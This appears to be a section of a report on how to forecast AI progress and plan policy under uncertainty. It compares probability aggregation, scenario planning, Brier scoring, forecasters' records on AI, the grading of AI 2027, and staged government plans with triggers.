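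Estimates of AI risk often multiply the probabilities of several steps. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses six, from people being able to build powerful AI systems to those systems permanently taking control from humanity. If any step is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe. In an invented example, Ana gives each of six steps a 30% chance, and Ben gives each a 90% chance. Ana's estimate of the risk is then about 0.07% and Ben's is about 53%, so their average is about 27%.

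| Method | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Ana's six steps multiplied | 0.07% |
| Ben's six steps multiplied | 53% |
| Average of their two totals | 27% |
| Average over every mix of their answers | 4.7% |
| Median over every mix of their answers | 2.0% |

The last two rows take each step's probability from either Ana or Ben at random, which gives 64 combinations. About two thirds of them have a risk of 2% or less, so someone who believed in this method could correctly say that we probably live in a low-risk world. The overall chance of catastrophe would still be 4.7%, because a few dangerous combinations contribute most of it. The median of 2.0% is the risk of a typical combination, and anyone who used it as betting odds would lose money over many such bets.

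Averaging estimates of the probability of an AI event gives the probability we want, whereas averaging estimates of the number of alien civilisations doesn't give the probability that there are none.

The larger gap in the table, between 27% and 4.7%, comes from two different assumptions. The 27% figure is based on the assumption that either Ana or Ben is right about everything. The 4.7% figure is based on the assumption that Ana could be right about some steps and Ben about others, with no connection between the steps. But somebody who expects AI to be easy to control probably also expects companies to deploy it carefully, because both beliefs come from the same general picture. The more closely such beliefs go together, the closer the answer should be to 27%.

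Forecasters sometimes combine odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. This method has often beaten a simple average on questions whose answers are now known, probably because, like quantile averaging, it works well when forecasters have seen much the same evidence and differ mostly through noise. For the two camps on extinction, the choice between the simple average of 10% and the 1.7% figure therefore depends on whether their disagreement is noise or a conflict between two theories, only one of which can be right. Weeks of discussion between well-informed people barely narrowed the gap, so noise is the less likely explanation.

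## Which has served better, scenario planning or probabilistic forecasting?

Weeks of argument did not settle the dispute about extinction, so someone who has to act may prefer to ask which method has worked better in the past. Forecasters state probabilities that anyone can check later, and they have a long record of scored forecasts, nearly all about the near future. Scenario planners mostly try to change how managers think. Nobody can test how Shell would have done in 1973 without Wack's scenarios, so the evidence for scenario planning consists of a few experiments and many success stories from practitioners.

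### What experiments on scenario planning found

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range is usually too narrow. Two experiments in Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) tested how scenarios affect these ranges, and another two tested whether people's beliefs were consistent with each other. He concluded that scenarios seem to work by offsetting one bias with another. People tend to ignore unusual outcomes, and a story makes such an outcome feel likelier than it should.

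Two opposite errors don't always cancel, though. Suppose an oil crisis has a 10% chance. A good story that raises a manager's estimate from 1% to 8% makes it more accurate, but the same story may raise a colleague's estimate from 8% to 30%, making it less accurate.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports on an almost 20-year project on expert forecasting. Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. In separate exercises, Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how the futures of Canada and Japan might unfold. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to more than 100%. The flexible thinkers who had forecast best in the main study were the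 most prone to this error, because they could see how almost any story might come true.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% does not fully correct them. Suppose an expert gives four futures 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. After imagining each one in detail, she gives them 75%, 40%, 20% and 15%, which total 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 restores the total to 100% but leaves her with 50%, 27%, 13% and 10%. The probability of the least likely future has more than tripled, although she has learned nothing new about it.

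In three more recent field experiments, experts used several scenarios to judge long-range investments (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Overall, the experts became neither more nor less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose if it did well in a scenario and fell if it did badly, so whoever chooses the scenarios also influences which investments look good. For example, a retraining programme for office workers would probably gain support after a workshop on mass automation and lose it after one on disappointing AI.

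One experiment compared the two methods directly. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, ran tournaments in which five university teams forecast world events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes the work of one team, the Good Judgment Project, whose thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. The team taught some volunteers to generate scenarios and others to reason about probabilities, for instance by checking how often similar events had happened before. The probability training improved accuracy more. This result favours forecasting only for answering forecasting questions. A scenario planner could fairly reply that the tournament didn't test whether people could notice questions missing from the list.

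Since January 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to value each company in three scenarios: an optimistic bull case, a middle base case and a pessimistic bear case. Peter Joos and his co-authors studied the reports up to 2010, and he summarises the results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*. When the gap between the bull and bear cases was wide, the company's business tended to change a lot over the following year, so the analysts did know something about which companies were risky.

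But their base cases were too optimistic at both the start and the end of the period. Joos argues that scenarios improve accuracy and reduce bias. That seems too strong, because the bias in the base case survived and all the bank's analysts had to follow the same rule, which left no comparison group within the bank. The useful information was in the distance between the extremes, which readers would have missed if they looked only at the base case.

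### Why a detailed story seems likely

Tetlock's experts were probably affected by the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two events together are more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%.

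The second figure should be no higher than the first, because every future with both events also includes the suspension. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Each added detail can likewise make a scenario more convincing but less probable.

The effect grows with the length of the story. Suppose an AI scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, but someone who finds every step convincing may well think it is more likely than not.

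Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by finding one weak step in a scenario and dismissing the outcome it leads to. There may be 20 different ways for AI to transform the economy, each with a 2% chance. If no two can happen together, the chance that one of them will happen is 40%, even though a critic could reasonably call each one far-fetched.

A runaway boom or a crash also makes a better story than an economy that grows somewhat faster for reasons that differ from industry to industry. Vivid scenarios could therefore persuade readers that outcomes cluster at two extremes when a moderate outcome is quite likely.

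### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a probabilistic forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In the version that IARPA used, each outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and these values, so lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass, and so a 30% chance that it won't. If it passes, her score is

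(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

If it fails, her score is 0.49 + 0.49, or 0.98. Always answering 50% earns 0.5, whatever happens.

If bills like this one really pass 70% of the time, she will average 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98, or 0.42. An overconfident colleague who says 90% scores 0.02 when he is right and 1.62 when he is wrong, for an average of 0.50. He is right that most of these bills will pass, but his overconfidence leaves him with the same average as someone who knows nothing and says 50%. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

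The score depends on more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.42, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry day averages a much better 0.02.

### What tournaments established

Brief training can improve people's forecasts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group in each of four years of the IARPA tournaments.

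Crowds are also well calibrated on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied. But crowds systematically overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some of the most consequential areas, so a good average can hide a poor record on the small share of questions that matter most to a government.

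AI systems have become good at short-range forecasting too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Cheap forecasts of this quality would let an institution ask hundreds of short-range questions about a scenario when it could once afford only ten. Adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

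### How forecasters did on AI

In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, AI was much harder to forecast than most subjects. Participants predicted near-term developments as well as catastrophes, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group of participants assigned to what happened in AI.

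| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four surprises are not independent, since a single mistake about the general pace of AI would produce them all. The forecasters also weren't cautious about every technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that carbon-capture machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

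Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the whole group's answers improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views on extinction deserve more trust. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views on extinction, so neither camp can yet claim that its members are better forecasters.

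Newer forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In 2025 he joined LEAP, the monthly expert panel, and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026.

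The greatest surprise was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, which is roughly 6% a year. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

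Some forecasts of AI capabilities were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which people expected a top score of about 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of 2025. The best score was 81%. Forecasters also expected AI to have had little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. Panels have underestimated what AI can do, but so far they have done well at predicting its economic effects, which are what a finance ministry plans around. They may keep doing well if the effects spread slowly, or they may have been right only because the effects have not started.

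The heads of AI companies, whom many people accuse of hype, did better than the panels. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. That is a good record on capabilities, but it covers only a year and a half, and they had commercial reasons to be optimistic in a period when optimism happened to be more accurate.

### Ranges that can't all be right

A point forecast can miss badly and still be reasonable if the forecaster gave a wide range around it. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist who works on AI security, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. They answered with ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth.

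Carlini could tell that his readers were overconfident without waiting for 2027. If one reader gives a range of 10 to 30 and another gives 50 to 80, at least one must be wrong. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, no possible answer fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at most half of the readers could be right, when 90% should have been. He saw the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among readers who expected mass unemployment and among those who expected AI to be a passing fad.

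Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI had reached the top of that range by October 2025. Anyone could have avoided this problem by giving a very wide range, as one reader did with $2 billion to $20 trillion. The participants were volunteers who read one researcher's blog, so they may not represent experts or officials, but they presumably knew more about AI than most of the public.

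This kind of overconfidence matters to readers of scenarios because it can create peaks. When narrow ranges centred on different values are pooled, the gaps between them look like outcomes that nobody expects. If the ranges were wide enough to reflect the forecasters' actual uncertainty, the same forecasts might merge into one broad peak.

### Grading *AI 2027*

People have checked *AI 2027* more carefully than any other AI scenario because it contains dates and numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that they aimed for "predictive accuracy", a goal few scenario planners would accept.

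In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, and it put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. It judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. The leading company's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

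The 65% grade is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Wigley and Raper had the same difficulty with climate scenarios, where the answer depended on whether one counted families or groups of scenarios. It was also unclear which forecast to measure progress against. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' original model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph they had published with an error in it.

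The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the score was low mostly because the authors had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start, rather than how fast its help was growing.

In April 2026, an outside reader's *AI 2027 Tracker*, which used simpler categories, listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or not yet testable. A supporter could ignore those 22 and report a success rate of 87%, while a critic could count them as failures and report 51%.

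The scenario's forecast of AI's contribution to research had been its weakest part, but by autumn it was the strongest. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the scenario, calculated from the speed-up METR had found at Anthropic that this contribution was five months ahead of the story. In August 2026, they had reported improvements to their forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and written that "we feel somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR published the speed-up, which their model had rated as very unlikely.

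So a story from April 2025 anticipated the acceleration better than a formal model from August 2026 by the same people. This is limited evidence in favour of detailed scenarios. *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, and its record rests on forecasts that could have proved wrong, which makes it very different from scenario planning as Shell practised it. People also remember the scenarios that came close and forget the others, and the story's boldest claims are about 2027 and later.

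### The dispute over probabilities

Many scenario planners think scoring scenarios for accuracy misses their purpose. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021), in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly*, a tongue-in-cheek guide from Oxford, write that "probabilities are impossible to use in radically uncertain contexts", which are the contexts where scenarios are useful. They also say that high, medium and low runs of a forecasting model are not scenarios. By that standard, Anthropic's three futures for the American economy are one model with different inputs. Ramirez and his colleagues would judge a set of scenarios by whether it helped a particular user with a particular decision, and they consider it a mistake to fault an old set for failing to predict what happened.

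Their position rules out comparing scenarios with events, so good planners have no way to build a record that distinguishes them from bad ones. The guide itself criticizes the profession's lack of quality control.

Derbyshire and colleagues make the more precise objection that nobody can list every possible outcome of an unprecedented event, or check the probabilities afterwards by counting similar cases. The record on AI gives them some support. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts about human-level AI against which to test anyone's calibration. They also report that existing forecasts are unstable. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. Rewording a question without changing the definition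 can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Even good forecasts of yes-or-no questions can leave out how large the losses are on average. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.1, the chance of a loss greater than 3 is 30%, and the mean loss is 11. With an index of 1.2, the chance is 27%, and the mean loss is 6. A forecaster who says 27% when the truth is 30% loses only about 0.002 on her Brier score, but someone who used her index to buy insurance would buy about half as much as they needed.

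The case for probabilities starts from limited budgets. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008) that scenarios without probabilities are of little use to decision-makers, and that detailed storylines make readers overconfident about a few futures and lead them to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Suppose a ministry can spend $1 billion on a programme that would save $10 billion in the extreme scenario and nothing otherwise. On average, the programme pays for itself only if that scenario has at least a 10% chance. A minister who funds it is acting as if the chance were that high, even if she has never estimated it.

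Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* describes the same problem in security policy. Officials facing new technology increasingly rely on war games, worst cases and even science fiction. They ask how much an event would matter instead of how likely it is. Brookings accepts that this "possibilistic" thinking avoids some errors that people make with probabilities, but warns that it has many biases of its own. For example, a striking scenario about killer robots can attract money that would be better spent on preventing a duller but likelier failure.

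Scenario planners can answer that a sensible government looks for policies that do well in every scenario, as the IMF's Deniz Igan recommended. Where such policies exist, the dispute hardly matters. It matters when a precaution is expensive and useful in only one future. Refusing to give a probability then leaves the choice to whoever tells the most persuasive story. A range, such as "between 5% and 30%", is often enough to decide. It isn't enough in the ministry's case, because 10% lies inside the range, but officials can see from it which estimate they need to improve. Sarma and colleagues favour combining the two methods.

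### Which method would reveal two peaks?

A set of scenarios can't by itself show that outcomes between the extremes are unlikely. Planners choose scenarios to be clearly different, so almost any good set looks like a few separate worlds, even when the quantity in question has one broad peak. Including a middle scenario doesn't show that such a world is possible either. Scenarios are more useful earlier, when nobody has thought of one of the peaks. A panel that has never considered an AI-driven boom won't give it a probability, and a scenario may prompt the panel to consider it.

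A forecast given as a single number hides two peaks, as Todd's errors illustrate. In early 2025, AI progress had sped up, and he did not know whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to its old pace. He writes that his forecasts were "often halfway between the two", but progress stayed on the faster trend. Someone who read only those figures would not have known that he was weighing two possibilities.

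Medians hide disagreement between people in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that LEAP's median forecasts for AI progress were low, while a quarter of its superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a very hard programming test, by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The minority was closer to the truth, and a report giving only the median would have omitted their forecast.

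Forecasters can show a gap between likely outcomes by answering several yes-or-no questions about the same quantity. The table shows two people who both expect mean growth of 8% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. One expects the earlier mixture of a slow world at 2% and a fast world at 15%, and the other expects a single bell curve.

| Chance that growth exceeds | Expects two worlds | Expects one broad spread |
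|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 67% |
| 7% | 46% | 56% |
| 9% | 46% | 44% |
| 12% | 45% | 27% |

The first column of answers barely changes between 5% and 12%, because that person sees almost no chance of landing in between.

Asking for ranges can also work. On one of Carlini's questions, about AI's ability at games, his readers split into two groups, one very confident that AI would succeed and the other very confident that it wouldn't. This shows that readers disagreed, but not whether any one of them expects two kinds of world. Finding that out requires asking each reader the whole series of questions.

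Probabilistic forecasting is therefore the better test for an empty middle, provided that the questions cover the whole range and the published results include more than a median. It reveals the shape of people's beliefs, but a single outcome is little evidence of whether that shape was right. If growth were 15%, the person who expected two worlds would have an average Brier score of 0.58 on the four questions, and the person who expected one broad spread would have 0.57. If growth were 8%, their scores would differ clearly, at 0.49 and 0.28. Questions about smaller quantities that can be resolved every year, such as benchmark results or company revenue, offer many more chances to identify forecasters who see a gap that isn't there.

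## How should a strategy be built when the middle may be empty?

Suppose a government is preparing for the next 20 years of AI and expects growth to be either 15%, if AI transforms the economy, or 2%, if it doesn't. It puts the chance of transformation at 46%, so its mean growth forecast is 8%.

The government has four plans. The plan for the ordinary world keeps today's spending and rules. The plan for the transformative world immediately funds large AI-testing laboratories, retraining programmes and more generous unemployment insurance. The plan for the average world funds all of these at the scale that 8% growth would require. The staged plan starts with whatever is cheap or slow to create, such as legal powers and trained staff, and commits the rest of the money only when agreed signs of transformation, called triggers, appear.

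The scores in the first two columns are invented. Higher is better.

| Plan | Ordinary world | Transformative world | Expected value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the ordinary world | 10 | −60 | −22.2 | 90 |
| For the transformative world | −10 | 30 | 8.4 | 20 |
| For the average world | 0 | −30 | −13.8 | 60 |
| Staged, with triggers | 6 | 15 | 10.1 | 15 |

The expected value weights the two scores by 54% and 46%. *Robust decision-making* (2025), a university lecture, describes regret as the loss from choosing incorrectly. It is the gap between a plan's score in a given world and the best score any plan gets there. The average-world plan falls 10 points short of the best plan in the ordinary world and 60 points short in the transformative one, so its maximum regret is 60.

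The staged plan has the highest expected value and the lowest maximum regret. The average-world plan does badly because it takes half the loss of full preparation for a third of the benefit. Compared with the ordinary-world plan, it loses 10 points if little changes, while full preparation loses 20. If transformation comes, it gains 30 points, while full preparation gains 90. It still beats the ordinary-world plan, which ignores transformation and is the worst on both measures.

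The government doesn't need to be sure of the 46%. If p is the chance of transformation, the expected values are:

- ordinary-world plan: 10 − 70p
- transformative-world plan: −10 + 40p
- average-world plan: −30p
- staged plan: 6 + 9p

The staged plan does better than the ordinary-world plan when p is above 4/79, or about 5%, and better than the transformative-world plan when p is below 16/31, or about 52%. Two ministers who put the chance at 10% and 50% could therefore agree on the staged plan while still disagreeing about the probability. The average-world plan is never the best of the four.

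### When a compromise plan would win

The answer would change if the average-world plan still scored 0 in the ordinary world but did well enough in the transformative one. It would have the lowest maximum regret if it scored more than 15 there. At a 46% chance of transformation, it would have the highest expected value if it scored more than about 22. That would mean getting about nine tenths of the benefit of full preparation for half the cost.

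Some precautions keep most of their value at half scale, while others lose nearly all of it. A half-size stock of medicine can save well over half the lives if doctors treat the most urgent patients first, but a flood wall half as high as the water protects almost nobody. A planner can therefore ask what half of each budget item would achieve, which is easier to answer than whether future outcomes are bimodal.

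A compromise also looks better if the middle isn't empty. Suppose a third world has growth of about 8%, the average-world plan scores 20 there and the staged plan 10, and the other two worlds keep their relative odds. The average-world plan has the higher expected value once the third world's probability passes about 71%. Someone who expects one broad cluster around 8% could reasonably assign a probability that high, and for them planning for the middle is correct.

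### Choosing without a probability

Planners who distrust probabilities altogether sometimes choose the plan with the lowest maximum regret. A weakness of this rule is that adding a plan nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an adviser adds a reckless fifth plan that scores −100 in the ordinary world and 100 in the transformative one. Every other plan then falls much further short of the best score in the transformative world. The staged plan's maximum regret rises to 85 and the transformative-world plan's to 70, so the transformative-world plan now has the lowest maximum regret, although neither plan has changed.

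Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a more thorough method, robust decision making, which they developed at RAND. Analysts usually predict the future first and then choose the best action for it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that this quest for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Robust decision making starts from the plans instead:

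1. The people affected agree on which plans to consider and what would count as success.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They look for the combinations of assumptions that make a plan fail. These become the scenarios that everyone discusses.
4. They change the plan so that it survives those scenarios, for example by adding a trigger, and test it again.

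Shell's planners wrote scenarios first and then asked what to do about them. Here the analysis produces the scenarios, and each one describes a weakness in a particular plan. The analysts also test every plan against growth of 5%, 8% and 11%, so they don't have to decide in advance whether the middle is empty. They will also find any plan that fails only in the middle.

Applying this to AI requires a model that links AI's abilities to the economy, but Sarma and colleagues write that no such model has validated parameters yet. If the model is wrong, thousands of runs would all miss the same failures.

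In *Tough enough?* (2022), Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the rule that usually goes with the method. This rule means choosing a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. One of their two philosophical challenges is that the rule may seem sensible only because people are implicitly using probabilities. A plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs is reassuring only to someone who assumes that the 100 failures are not the most likely futures. Counting runs this way resembles Wigley and Raper's decision to treat 35 climate scenarios as equally likely.

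The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for an acceptable plan when a better one may exist. If the government in the example accepts any score of at least −10, both the staged plan and the transformative-world plan pass in both worlds, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. If it requires at least 0, only the staged plan passes, and if it requires 20, no plan does. The decision therefore depends largely on where people set the standard.

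### Forecasting which world is coming

Malcolm Murray, who argued against expecting 8% growth, proposes forecasting in two stages. Forecasters first estimate how likely each kind of world is, then make separate forecasts for each. A finance ministry would get one revenue forecast for a boom, another for ordinary growth, and the probability of a boom, so it would not have to budget for the average.

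The second stage is most useful when the worlds differ a lot, and the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did not expect them to. The first stage is harder to check, because a forecaster who gives a 46% chance to a transformed economy in 2046 won't learn for 20 years how good her judgement was.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, suggest getting round this by taking a set of long-range scenarios and writing, for each one, a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show whether the world is moving towards it. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Signs of a triumphant China would include control of a disputed island by the end of 2020, economic growth above 10% in 2023, and a larger African audience for Chinese state television than for Voice of America.

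Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. For example, "Will official figures show that American output per hour grew by more than 4% in 2028?" passes the test, while "Will AI transform the economy?" does not.

Intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs such as troop movements, but Scoblic and Tetlock list several advantages of using forecasts instead. Precise questions leave less room for analysts to see what they expect, and a varied cluster of questions keeps one striking event from dominating the assessment. Forecasts also give warning before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise the chance that China takes Taiwan from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can respond before any takeover.

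A question helps more when its likely answer differs more between scenarios. The question about China's growth was a weak choice because the country's economy had last grown by 10% in 2010 and was unlikely to do so again in any of the four scenarios. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026) turn the approach into a five-step procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. They break each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals those forces would produce, and keep the questions with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers would most improve a decision.

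The government's four plans show how to calculate this. The table assumes that the chance of transformation is initially 46% and that the government sees whether a sign appears before it chooses a plan.

| Sign | Chance it appears, transformative world | Chance it appears, ordinary world | Chance of transformation if it appears | If it doesn't | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% | 53% | 30% | 0.3 |
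| Strong | 80% | 20% | 77% | 18% | 3.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9.1 |

The weak sign is nearly worthless because it usually appears whether or not transformation is coming. High scores on AI tests are probably a sign of this kind, since people who think AI will spread as slowly as electricity did also expect the scores to keep rising. Faster productivity growth in hospitals, building firms and shops would be much stronger evidence, but it would come years later, so planners who want an early warning have to rely on weaker evidence.

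More signs help only if they are partly independent. Two independent strong signs would raise the chance of transformation to 93%, but if the second sign always follows the first, the chance stays at 77%. Many AI indicators probably rise and fall together, because they depend on the same few models and the same supply of chips.

Forecasters may also be worst at predicting what the government most needs to know. Scoblic and Tetlock admit that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, says that analysts do quite well when they extend present trends, but that even seasoned ones might as well guess when they try to forecast a break from the norm. A move from 2% growth to 15% would be such a break. A cluster of questions is more useful for noticing a change that has begun than for predicting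 when it will begin.

Policymakers also have to act on the answers. According to fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a study of an American intelligence tournament and a similar project found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock think the main obstacle is organisational, because daily business keeps officials' attention on the present.

### Triggers that may come too late

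One way to get officials to act on evidence is to agree beforehand how they will respond to it. Sarma and colleagues' report for RAND partly recommends this. (Language models did the primary drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The report advises governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI in the same way.

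They also recommend clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to rethink any plan that assumes slow progress.

The same report later warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute whether AI has crossed a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires officials to hold a review but leaves the outcome open. A required review is safer than an automatic rule, but it gives a reluctant government an easy way to do nothing.

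The trigger for AI research is open to such disputes, because whether AI already automates half of the research at Anthropic depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or importance. The trigger therefore fails Scoblic and Tetlock's clairvoyance test. Outsiders would also struggle to check it, since the companies hold the evidence and, as Sarma and colleagues note, have commercial reasons not to share it.

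Even a precise trigger can come too late. Suppose the length of the software tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, about the pace METR has measured, and the government needs two years to train staff and pass laws. In two years the length doubles six times, or grows 64-fold. To be ready when AI can do a four-week project, which is about 160 working hours, the government has to start when AI can do tasks of two and a half hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had passed that mark by May 2026, so on these assumptions a government that hadn't started by then was already late.

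A trigger of two and a half hours would hardly be a trigger, because AI might well reach that level in both worlds. Slow preparations therefore have to begin without waiting for a sign, and triggers suit only measures that a government can carry out faster than AI is changing. Sarma and colleagues divide policies along similar lines:

- Support for research and training should continue whatever people believe about dates.
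- Safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages as they appear, but the systems that deliver it must exist beforehand, because building them takes years.

The staged plan's lead over full preparation depends on its triggers prompting the government to respond in time. Its score of 15 in the transformative world could combine an 80% chance of a timely response, which scores 27, with a 20% chance of a late one, which scores −33. If the chance of a timely response falls below about 74%, preparing fully from the start has the higher expected value. A government that doubts it can respond in time should therefore spend more in advance.

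Preparing early also has drawbacks, which Sarma and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate. Strict rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. These losses are spread out and slow to appear, while a disaster that follows a lack of preparation is obvious to everyone. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend would come too late.

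### Spreading preparations over early and late dates

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to the date when transformative AI arrives. He describes two mistakes officials make when experts give them a wide range of dates. Some pick whichever date in the range suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal, because experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, which Ord thinks probably won't happen until the change is under way, when only the crudest responses will be left.

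He recommends dividing work among different possible arrival dates, with somewhat more effort on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on it too much and neglect work that takes years to produce results.

Ord's example is a book that needs five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, accounting for AI leaves it as their best option about half the time.

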